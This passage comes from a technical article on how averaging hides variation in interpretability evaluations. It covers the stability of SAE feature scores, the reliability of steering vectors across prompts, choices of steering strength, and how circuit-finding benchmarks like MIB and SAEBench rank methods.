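- the corpus: the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), the web text collection C4, Wikipedia, or source code
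- the draw: five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original description and three paraphrases of it

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score was 0.655 on the Pile, 0.671 on Wikipedia, 0.673 on C4 and 0.688 on code. These means are close, but the scores of individual features were inconsistent across the four corpora, with an ICC of 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

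| What changed | Simulation, Pythia / Apertus | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Apart from fuzzing, the scores varied little when only the wording changed. They were much less stable when the passages were replaced with passages from a new corpus or a new sample from the same one.

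The ranking of features was also unstable. Two random lists of ten from 239 features share 0.4 features on average. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the top-ten lists from two draws overlapped 0.82 times as much as random lists would. The overlap for detection and purity was also close to chance, while the overlap for fuzzing was about five to six times chance. When only the wording changed, the top ten for detection kept about nine of its features. This instability matters because researchers often pick a few high-scoring features to steer a model or build a circuit.

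Similar descriptions can get different simulation scores. One Pythia-160M feature got almost the same description in all five draws, along the lines of "algebraic equations and variable assignments". Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

### What makes the ICC low

A low ICC can result from large noise or from small differences between features, and the second explanation is important for detection. The test uses ten activating and ten random passages with yes-or-no answers, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. Within each draw, the standard deviation across features was only 0.05 to 0.06. Most features therefore differ by about one answer, and many must be tied. A top ten taken from tied features depends partly on how the software breaks ties.

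Mean fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing. Paulo and colleagues, using other models and SAEs, found a median of about 0.76. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on fuzzing alone, but their low ICCs may be weak evidence about setups in which the scorer does much better than chance.

For simulation, even the mean changed between draws:

| Mean score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
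|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Detection, Pythia-160M | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Independent noise in 239 features would move the mean by only about 0.02. The changes in the mean are far larger and follow nearly the same pattern in both models, so something in each draw must have raised or lowered all the features' scores together. The software may have picked passages at the same ranks for every feature.

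The version of the ICC used for draws counts such a shared shift as variation within features. Without the shift, the published means and standard deviations imply an ICC of about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B, which are still very low. A shared shift also can't change the order of the features, so it doesn't explain why the top tens overlap no more than expected by chance. Individual features are still unstable, but part of the apparent random noise in the simulation scores is probably a systematic effect of the procedure.

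### The procedure matters more than the SAE design

People use these scores to compare SAE designs, so van der Ben and colleagues also tested three designs on each model. They then estimated how much each factor contributes to the variance in scores:

| Share of variance, Pythia / Apertus | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% / 39% | 60% / 46% | 48% / 29% | 24% / 23% |
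| Draw | 50% / 47% | 20% / 17% | 11% / 8% | 63% / 62% |
| Explainer | 5% / 5% | 11% / 9% | 11% / 6% | 7% / 9% |
| Wording | 4% / 5% | 8% / 13% | 29% / 57% | 7% / 5% |
| SAE design | 2% / 3% | 1% / 15% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |

For simulation on Pythia-160M, their main discussion gives 59% for draws and under 7% for design, while their detailed results, shown here, give 50% and 2%. Design is a minor factor in both.

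The percentages in each column add up to about 100 with no share for differences between features, so they compare the five factors with one another and don't show how much of the total variance each explains. They also depend on the options tested. Moving from Wikipedia to source code is a big change, while the three SAE designs are fairly similar.

On Pythia-160M, the largest gap between designs was in mean simulation scores, at 0.76 for a standard SAE and 0.60 for a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. Their fuzzing scores were practically equal. A new draw changed a single SAE's mean simulation score by as much as 0.65. If researchers test two designs on the same draw, a shared shift should largely cancel out. Comparing numbers from different papers is riskier, so van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist.

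They also caution that a low ICC across corpora isn't necessarily a fault. A feature may score differently on Wikipedia and source code because it is specific to one domain, which is a real property of the feature. This explanation is less plausible for the Pile and C4, which are both general text, but scores were also unstable between those two.

Their evidence is also limited to a single scorer model, one layer of each language model, and at most 267 features per experiment. They didn't test every combination of factors, so the variance shares are approximate.

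### Which features enter the mean

The average also depends on which features are included. Some features are dead: they never activate, so they have no examples to describe. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that about 20% of features were dead in standard SAEs with a dictionary of about 4,000. Suppose the live features of such an SAE average 0.80 on detection, and another SAE has no dead features and averages 0.78. The first SAE has the higher mean if only live features are included. If dead features are counted as guesses and scored 0.5, its mean drops to 0.74, which is lower than the second SAE's.

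Whether a feature counts as dead depends on the text and the length of the pieces it is cut into. For an SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 15% per layer never activated on 10 million tokens of web text cut into 256-token pieces. The figure was 5% with 1,024-token pieces, the length used in training, and 1% with 256-token pieces from a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

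Other features are active too rarely to test. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, 264 Apertus-8B features had at least one activating passage in some corpus, but only 130 had ten. Requiring a minimum number of examples can also affect two SAEs unequally. Paulo and colleagues compared an SAE with 16,000 features to a larger one. On their web text, 10% of the features in the smaller SAE activated fewer than 200 times, compared with about 30% in the larger SAE. The larger SAE had the higher median detection score, 0.74 against 0.70. If rare features are harder to describe, a minimum number of examples would remove more of the difficult features from the larger SAE and account for part of its lead.

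Even the live features may form two distinct groups, and an average over both may describe neither well. Brzozowski and Chung compared the direction that each feature detects with the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The distribution of their alignment scores had two peaks, one for features whose directions agree and one for features whose directions are nearly unrelated. Features with higher alignment tended to have better interpretability scores, although the correlation was only 0.32.

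Features also differ in whether they reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from another random starting point. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports higher detection scores for the features that reappear. Activation frequency alone is a poor predictor of which features reappear. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it had an AUC of 0.610, compared with 0.869 for six statistics together. Removing rarely active features would therefore be an unreliable way to remove unstable ones.

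### Dense features and the choice of weights

Features at the other extreme have a high density, meaning they are active on a large share of tokens. The densities of all the features add up to the mean L0. If an SAE has 16,384 features and a mean L0 of 50, and ten of its features are each active on half of all tokens, those ten make up 0.06% of the dictionary but supply 5 of the 50 active features on an average token. A random sample of 1,000 features would include 0.6 of them on average, so their scores would have almost no effect on the mean.

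Dense features aren't always meaningless. In a case study in *Circuits Updates*, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) report that their team at Anthropic had earlier seen many uninterpretable dense features with one SAE design. After changes to the training, that design had about as many dense features as the others, and its dense features were roughly as interpretable.

Weighting each feature by its density instead of equally can reverse a comparison. In this made-up example, two SAEs each have 9,000 rare features, active on 0.01% of tokens, and 1,000 common ones, active on 1%:

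| | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Mean detection, SAE X | Mean detection, SAE Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features | 90% | 8.3% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Common features | 10% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Equal weights | | | 0.825 | 0.755 |
| Frequency weights | | | 0.62 | 0.80 |

An average of 9,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9 rare features and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 common features are active per token, which gives the shares of 8.3% and 91.7%. SAE X is better when features are weighted equally, and SAE Y is better when they are weighted by frequency.

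An equally weighted mean measures how well we can expect to understand a feature picked at random from the dictionary. It suits cataloguing features or searching for rare concepts. A frequency-weighted mean describes a feature picked at random from those active on a typical token, which is closer to what someone encounters when explaining a model's output. But a few dense features can dominate this mean, so a small sample may estimate it poorly.

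### Scoring only the strongest activations

Researchers also choose which activations of a feature to test. Lindsey and colleagues showed Claude pairs of sentences that differ in one concept and asked which sentence activates a given feature. They calculated accuracy both as a plain average and with each pair weighted by activation strength. If Claude is right on a pair with a strength of 0.9 and wrong on pairs with strengths of 0.2 and 0.1, the plain accuracy is 33% and the weighted accuracy is 75% (0.9 ÷ 1.2). Weighting gives higher scores to descriptions that fit the strongest activations, even if they don't fit the weaker ones.

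Paulo and colleagues divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength and tested ten passages from each group. Descriptions written from only the strongest examples did worse on the weaker activations. A test that also used only the strongest examples would not have revealed this.

The loss was small on average, with a median detection score of 0.72 for descriptions based on the strongest examples and 0.74 for those based on random examples. Scores for individual features could differ much more, in either direction. For a feature about buffers, the description based on the strongest examples was about something that separates or protects. The random examples also included "buff" and the name "Buffy", and the broader description raised detection from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, random examples led to a vague description of prepositions and articles,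 and detection fell from 0.89 to 0.54. Paulo and colleagues picked these two features as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such large changes are.

### Other scores averaged over features and concepts

Some features get a low score because they are described by the text that activates them, when their effect on the model's output would be easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but is activated by text with no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6. When they instead described features by their effect on the output, features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better than those with high ones. A low mean may therefore include features that people could understand from their effects.

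*SAEBench* also uses averages when it scores SAEs on specific concepts. One score measures absorption, in which a general feature fails on certain inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may be active on 95% of those words but not on an arbitrary 5%. The average suggests occasional misses, but if "sugar" is among the absorbed words, the feature could miss it every time. A score pooled over all the letters can also hide one letter whose feature works badly.

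The same issue arises when sparse probing results are averaged over concepts. For each concept, such as positive sentiment, Karvonen and colleagues find the feature whose activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then test how well that feature alone can classify new examples. An SAE with 80% accuracy on every concept has the same mean as one with 95% on half the concepts and 65% on the rest. The second SAE would be better for studying a concept in the first half but worse for studying any of the others.

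Features that score high on one test don't necessarily do well on others. Puri and colleagues treated individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features and selected the 10% with the highest simulation scores from a sample of 1,000. Their descriptions were only marginally better than those of the whole sample for writing new texts that activate the feature, and their purity was worse. Scores varied so much between features that Puri and colleagues published the full distributions and gave means only where these helped the analysis.

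## Steering: average effects and the inputs that move the wrong way

Researchers build a steering vector by averaging over training questions, then judge it by its average effect on test prompts. The first average can produce a direction that fits few of the questions it came from. The second can be positive even if the vector pushes the model away from the target answer on many prompts.

### An average effect of +0.8

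Each training question contributes one activation difference to the steering vector. If the trait is short-sightedness, a question may offer the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the difference is the activation for the short-sighted answer minus the activation for the patient one. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Averaging keeps what they have in common and tends to cancel what varies between questions. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has length 3.

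The second average is the mean steerability over the test prompts. A prompt's steerability is the slope of its logit difference against steering strength. Tan and colleagues call a prompt anti-steerable if this slope is negative, so that adding more of the vector makes the target answer less likely.

Suppose the slope is +2 on 60% of prompts and −1 on the other 40%. The mean is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8, although no prompt has a slope near 0.8. With these two slopes, the mean stays positive until two thirds of the prompts are anti-steerable. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show this split either, because it measures uncertainty about the mean, not the range of effects across prompts. The standard deviation here is 1.47, so with 500 test prompts the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.93, which excludes zero even though 40% of prompts have a negative slope.

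The share of anti-steerable prompts depends on the definition. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counts a prompt as anti-steerable if adding the vector at strength 1 lowers the logit difference. The slope-based definition counts it if the logit difference has a negative slope across all the strengths tested. Suppose a prompt's logit differences are −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, −0.2 and −0.5 as the strength rises from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. The prompt is anti-steerable under Braun's definition, because adding the vector at strength 1 lowers the logit difference from 0 to −0.2. It is not anti-steerable under the slope-based definition, because subtracting the vector lowers the logit difference enough to make the slope +0.86. Braun's definition suits someone who only wants to add the vector. Under both definitions, a tiny decrease counts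 as much as a large one, and the model may still choose the target answer after steering.

The scale matters too. Some earlier work measured the probability of the target answer instead of the logit difference. On a single prompt, the two always move in the same direction, but their averages need not:

| | Logit difference, before / after | Probability of target, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −6 / −2 | 0.2% / 11.9% |
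| Prompt 2 | 1 / −1 | 73.1% / 26.9% |
| Mean change | +1 | −17 points |

On average, the vector succeeds when measured in logits but fails when measured in probability. The share of prompts that move the wrong way is 50% on both scales.

### The spread within and between datasets

Tan and colleagues were the first to report how steering effects vary from prompt to prompt. Most of their 40 datasets come from a collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 questions for each trait, from political views to a wish to avoid being shut down. They used 40% of each dataset to build the steering vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test it.

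Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some negative ones. On datasets with a high median slope, such as the one for willingness to accept a neutral change of goal, the slopes formed one broad cluster. On datasets with a low median, such as the one for short-sightedness, they more often formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes below zero. A mean near zero can therefore come from a vector that has strong but opposite effects on different prompts. On many of the worst datasets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable, meaning that their slopes were negative.

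In Braun's thesis, which covers 36 of these datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share of anti-steerable prompts ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset. Across seven ways of writing the training prompts, that share averaged between 9.5% and 22.5% on the six most steerable datasets and about half on the six least steerable. For some of the seven ways, the mean effect on the six least steerable datasets was also negative.

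Part of the spread comes from how the questions label their answers. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the target answer, and Yes or No where that applied. The vectors still worked better for some labels than for others, and the label that worked better differed between datasets. A model's familiar bias toward answer A doesn't explain this, because a constant preference is present with and without steering and doesn't change the slope.

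For example, suppose a vector adds 1 to every prompt's slope through the trait itself, then adds another 2 when the target answer is B and subtracts 2 when it is A. The slopes are +3 and −1. On a dataset with equal numbers of A and B answers, the mean slope is +1, which matches the trait's effect, but half of the prompts are anti-steerable. Balancing the labels removes the label bias from the mean but leaves it in each prompt's slope. In the real data, labels explained much of the variance on some datasets and little on others, so there must be other causes too.

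Tan and colleagues also checked whether they had steered the worst datasets at the wrong layer. They searched all the layers again for those datasets and found that the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used.

The pattern partly held in their other model, Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77 for a dataset's mean steerability and 0.47 for the variance of its slopes. Average steerability seems to carry over between these models better than the unevenness of steering does. The 0.47 may overstate the agreement in variance, because datasets with a higher mean also tended to have a higher variance.

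Results also changed when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steering usually still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well with the ordinary prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But vectors transferred somewhat less well between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently. This matters because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

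### When one direction fits

Braun tested whether the training differences could explain why steering is unreliable. For each dataset, Braun built a steering vector from 250 questions and measured the cosine similarity between that vector and each question's difference. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger mean effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts, and both rank correlations were statistically significant.

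The lengths of the vectors give a sense of how much agreement there was. On the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and on the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences have the same length L and the vector s has length |s|, their average similarity to the vector follows directly:

> average cosine similarity = average of (dᵢ · s) ÷ (L × |s|) = |s|² ÷ (L × |s|) = |s| ÷ L

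A ratio of two therefore implies an average similarity of about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees, and a ratio above four implies a similarity below 0.25, or an angle above 75 degrees. Even where steering works well, the vector points in a rather different direction from most of the individual differences it averages.

Too little training data can't explain this. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports cosine similarities above 0.99 between vectors built from different samples of 200 to 500 questions. The mean is therefore precise, even though the differences it averages still vary widely.

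The second predictor is how well the activations for target and non-target answers separate along the steering direction. Braun measured this with the discriminability index:

> d′ = distance between the two means ÷ √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. A higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* found that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability across several model families, after controlling for major confounders.

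Braun concludes that adding one constant vector is too simple for some traits. If the differences point in many directions, a shift that suits one prompt will be wrong for another. A model that uses different circuits for different templates could produce this pattern.

Another direction might separate the answers better. On the least steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped along the steering direction, but standard linear classifiers found directions that separated them almost completely. This is weak evidence that the model represents the trait clearly, because Braun fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions and then plotted those same activations. With more dimensions than activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

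Agreement among the differences predicts which datasets will steer well, but not which prompts will fail. In Braun's comparison of the seven training formats, vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on the formats. Their mean effects were similar, and for many pairs of formats the correlation across datasets was above 0.8. Correlations across individual prompts were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors can therefore have similar average effects but fail on different prompts, so being anti-steerable isn't a fixed property of a prompt.

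The same experiment suggests that making the differences agree more does not solve the problem. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts increased the agreement, but no prompt format steered clearly better than the others. A likely reason is that a shared instruction adds the same component to every difference, whether or not that component helps on the test prompts, which contain no such instruction.

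### Scores by concept

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but most people want to steer free text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE features. A language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, one each for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero.

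The order of averaging matters here, as it does for faithfulness. *AxBench* scores each response first, then averages the scores. Suppose one response expresses the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2), and another does the reverse (0, 2, 2). Both score zero. Averaging the ratings first would give 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, although neither response is any good.

| Method | Mean overall score (0–2) | Win rate against SAE features |
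|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE features | 0.165 | 50.0% |

The win rate compares two methods concept by concept and counts ties as half a win. The difference of means scores 45% higher than SAE features on average, but its win rate is 58.7%, so SAE features match or beat it on many concepts.

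The win rates also allow a rough estimate of the spread. At layer 20 of the smaller model, the SSV method had a mean score of 0.001, so it must have scored zero on nearly every concept. Its win rate against SAE features was still 32.0%, and nearly all of that must come from ties at zero. Since a tie counts as half a win, SAE features must also have scored zero on about 64% of the concepts. Their mean of 0.151 therefore combines those zeros with an average of about 0.42 on the remaining concepts.

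The 64% of concepts that scored zero may still be steerable, because each concept's score rests on only five responses. Nonzero responses score between 1 and 2, so a mean of 0.151 implies that between 8% and 15% of responses scored above zero. If every concept had the same success rate within that range, between 44% and 68% of them would still score zero by chance. Concepts may really differ in how well they can be steered, but the win rates and the mean aren't enough to tell.

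Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, provide better evidence because they tested each of their 150 concepts on 50 prompts. They counted a response as a success if it expressed the concept and answered the prompt coherently, and they left out cases in which the model already did so without steering. Steering with a difference of means gave these success rates:

| Model | All concepts | Surface form | Kind of response | Persona or topic |
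|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.1% | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

Surface-form instructions, such as using emojis or capital letters, had about half the success rate of the other groups in all three models, although one might expect them to be the easiest. The overall average therefore depends on the mix of concepts tested. If 80% of the concepts concerned surface form and the rest were split evenly among the other groups, Gemma's average would fall from 22% to about 15%. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) sorts its concepts by domain and by three levels of detail, which makes this kind of breakdown possible.

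### Side effects in one number

A steering vector can make a model express the target concept and still damage its other abilities. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on a broader set of tests, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. They rescaled the losses for eleven side effects and took their plain average. In both models they tested, any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect.

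An average loss of 0.12 could mean a loss of 0.12 on all eleven tests, or a loss of 0.66 on two of them and none on the other nine. Gains can also offset losses, and some weak steering improved performance on unrelated tests. Yang and colleagues report that the ranking of methods changes from one side effect to another, so the average is a poor guide for a developer who cares mostly about one ability.

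Their test of steering in other languages shows two failures with nearly the same score. They built the vectors in English, applied them to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and divided the average gain in overall score in those languages by the gain in English:

| Gemma-2-2B | Gain in concept rating, English / other | Loss in instruction following, English / other | Loss in fluency, English / other | Share of overall gain kept |
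|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 43% |

Steering with the difference of means expressed the concept just as well in other languages, but text quality dropped sharply. FLAS, which uses a trained network to move the activations, lost more than half of its effect on the concept, so the two methods need different fixes. These results pool four languages, so they could hide a method that does well in Spanish and badly in Korean.

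### Choosing the strength

The steering strength has to be high enough for the concept to appear and low enough for the text to remain coherent. Fan and colleagues found that as strength increases, the success rate first rises and then falls. The range of strengths that works varies a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength is enough to go from no effect to incoherent text.

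A researcher must therefore decide how many prompts share one strength. In this made-up example, a 1 marks a success:

| Prompt | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept X, prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept X, prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Concept Y, prompt 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept Y, prompt 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same twelve results support four success rates:

- 42% on average over all strengths
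- 50% with the best single strength
- 75% with the best strength for each concept
- 100% with the best strength for each prompt

On a fixed set of results, choosing the best setting separately for each input or group of inputs can't give a lower average score than choosing one setting for all of them, because each input or group scores at least as high as it would with the shared setting.

Published evaluations set the steering strength in different ways. Yang and colleagues used one strength per method for their tests across languages, so a low score may mean that the shared strength was wrong for many concepts, not that the method can't steer towards them. Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, which removes this problem but hides how much tuning was needed and the differences between prompts that share a concept.

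*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests each of 512 concepts with five questions and keeps the highest score that any steering strength achieved on each question. This is a reasonable way to measure whether some strength works, but a user who doesn't know the best strength in advance will do worse. Taking the maximum also lets chance errors in judging raise the score. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of failures, independently each time, a question that fails at all ten strengths tested still has a 65% chance of at least one pass.

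Testing on new prompts prevents part of this optimism. Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the strength on five instructions and scored it on five others. Yang and colleagues chose theirs on the full set of English test prompts and acknowledge that this may inflate the English results. The bias should be smaller than if they had chosen a strength for each question, because they chose only one per method.

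In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underrated SAEs. They describe it as using one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each feature by cross-validation. However, *AxBench* reports choosing a strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected and labelled the features in a new way, and they found that SAEs came close to a standard fine-tuning method, though not to prompting. The new features and labels are a more plausible reason for the improvement than the choice of strength.

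Searching for a steering strength prompt by prompt is sometimes realistic. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the first few generated tokens whether a strength will succeed. For each prompt, they tried up to 20 of the most promising strengths and stopped when a judge accepted a response. This reached about 98% of the success rate of a full search while generating about 11% as many tokens. The method requires a judge at the time of use, so the result doesn't apply to a system that must answer on its first attempt.

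The scoring rule affects which steering strength looks best. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) asks a judge only whether the concept is present, and any related word is enough. A response that repeats "joy" until it reaches the length limit would pass. This rule is adequate for studying when a concept appears, but it can't detect when the strength is too high.

Researchers can also raise an average by leaving out prompts. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) includes a separate analysis of "steerable examples", the prompts that respond clearly to steering, to measure the best achievable result. If we kept only the prompts with a positive slope in the 60/40 example, the mean would rise from +0.8 to +2. That number describes only the prompts on which steering works, so researchers have to report it with those prompts' share of the total.

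### Steering that depends on the input

Steering effects vary between prompts partly because the same vector is added every time. Newer methods adjust to the input. One method that Yang and colleagues tested, PSR, multiplies a learned direction by a gate that depends on the current activation, so the steering strength varies from token to token. Another, HyperSteer, uses a separate network to generate a new vector from the model's activations and a description of the target.

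The mean can understate what such a method achieves. Suppose a gate in the 60/40 example turns steering off for 80% of the anti-steerable prompts, but also for 20% of the prompts that respond well. The mean effect rises only from 0.80 to 0.88 (0.48 × 2 − 0.08 × 1), while the share of prompts that move the wrong way falls from 40% to 8%, a much larger improvement for anyone who needs reliable steering.

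So far, conditioning on the input has not removed the side effects. The version of PSR that acts on all layers raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller Gemma model and 1.30 on the larger one, more than prompting did. Its average side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, and prompting still had the better balance overall.

For some purposes, a positive mean is enough. A researcher who wants to show that a direction has some causal influence on a behaviour can rely on the mean, as long as a random direction of the same length does not have the same effect. The mean also works when good and bad results offset each other, such as when making a large collection of generated reviews somewhat more cheerful. If someone will filter the outputs, for example when generating training data, the failures waste only computing time. In red-teaming, where testers look for ways to make a model misbehave,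 a vector may be useful even if it works on only a small share of prompts.

When a vector is supposed to make a model refuse dangerous requests, successes on some prompts don't offset failures on others. Strengthening a refusal that the model would have given anyway adds nothing, while weakening a single refusal can turn it into an answer. The relevant numbers are how many prompts move the wrong way and how many of those change the model's decision.

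## Pooling over models and tasks: leaderboards and claims of generality

A steering vector's mean effect describes one trait in one model. To show that a method works more generally, researchers test it on several models and tasks, and a leaderboard averages the results into one number per method. This average is only meaningful if a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another, and if the weight given to each task and model is justified. To support a claim about language models in general, the tested models must also be representative of the rest.

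### How MIB scores a method

The *MIB* benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues use each method to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measure the faithfulness of each circuit. Plotting faithfulness against the share of edges, k, gives a curve and two scores:

> CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under the curve
>
> CMD (circuit-model distance) = area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1

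A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. The two scores are measured on different circuits, even for the same method. The circuits for CPR keep the edges that raise the logit difference most, while those for CMD keep the edges with the largest effect in either direction.

Each area is an average over circuit sizes, weighting each range of sizes by its width. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges get half the weight, and circuits with less than 1% of the edges get about 1%. A method could therefore be the best at finding small circuits, which are the easiest to study, and gain almost nothing in its score.

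The largest "circuit" is the whole model, so its faithfulness is always 1. If a method recovers nothing with up to half of the edges, the line from 0 at k = 0.5 to 1 at k = 1 still adds 0.25 to its CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve. Circuits chosen at random had a CPR between 0.25 and 0.32, so a method with a CPR of 0.26 has found almost nothing.

### Rankings by model and task

*MIB* reports results for 11 combinations of model and task. This table gives the CPR of three methods. EAP-IG-inputs is the usual form of EAP-IG, and EAP-IG-activations takes its steps between activations instead of inputs. NAP-IG scores single neurons instead of edges.

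| Task and model | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | NAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.76 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.71 |
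| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.87 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Hard science, Llama-3.1 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Mean | 1.56 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the highest mean of the methods that Mueller and colleagues ran on all 11 combinations of model and task, but it is best or tied for best on only 6 of them. NAP-IG has a much lower mean, yet it does best on multiple-choice questions in Gemma and Llama. It does no better than chance on science questions in Llama. Someone who chose a method by its mean would pick the wrong one for studying multiple-choice answering in Llama.

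The ranking by CMD is even less consistent. EAP-IG-activations has a lower distance than EAP-IG-inputs in four combinations, the same in four and a higher one in three. Its mean is still worse, at 0.095 against 0.068, because it does badly on both sets of science questions in Llama. Without those two results, its mean is better, at 0.041 against 0.047. Many of these differences may be due to chance, since some are only 0.01 and the multiple-choice test set has just 50 questions.

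Counting every combination of model and task equally doesn't give equal weight to each model or each task. Llama supplies five of the 11 results and GPT-2 small only one. The indirect object task supplies four and arithmetic one. This is mainly because the benchmark concentrates on tasks a model can already do well, which excludes GPT-2 small from every task except the indirect object one.

Scores on the indirect object task are also higher, so they can dominate a plain average. The leaderboard therefore shows a second average, taken after the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), has converted each score x to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one method scores 3.2 and 0.3 on two tasks, and another scores 1.6 and 1.5. The first has the higher plain average (1.75 against 1.55), but the second has the higher average after the sigmoid (0.82 against 0.77). The sigmoid limits the influence of very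 high scores, but it treats a score of 1.5 the same on every task, even if that score is easier to reach on some tasks than others.

*SAEBench* reports a ranking of SAE designs that depends on the model. One of its tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that should recognise a person's profession but has also learned to rely on gender. Karvonen and colleagues switch off the SAE features most related to gender and measure how much the classifier improves. Matryoshka SAEs did clearly better than other designs at the usual levels of sparsity in Gemma-2-2B, but not in Pythia-160M.

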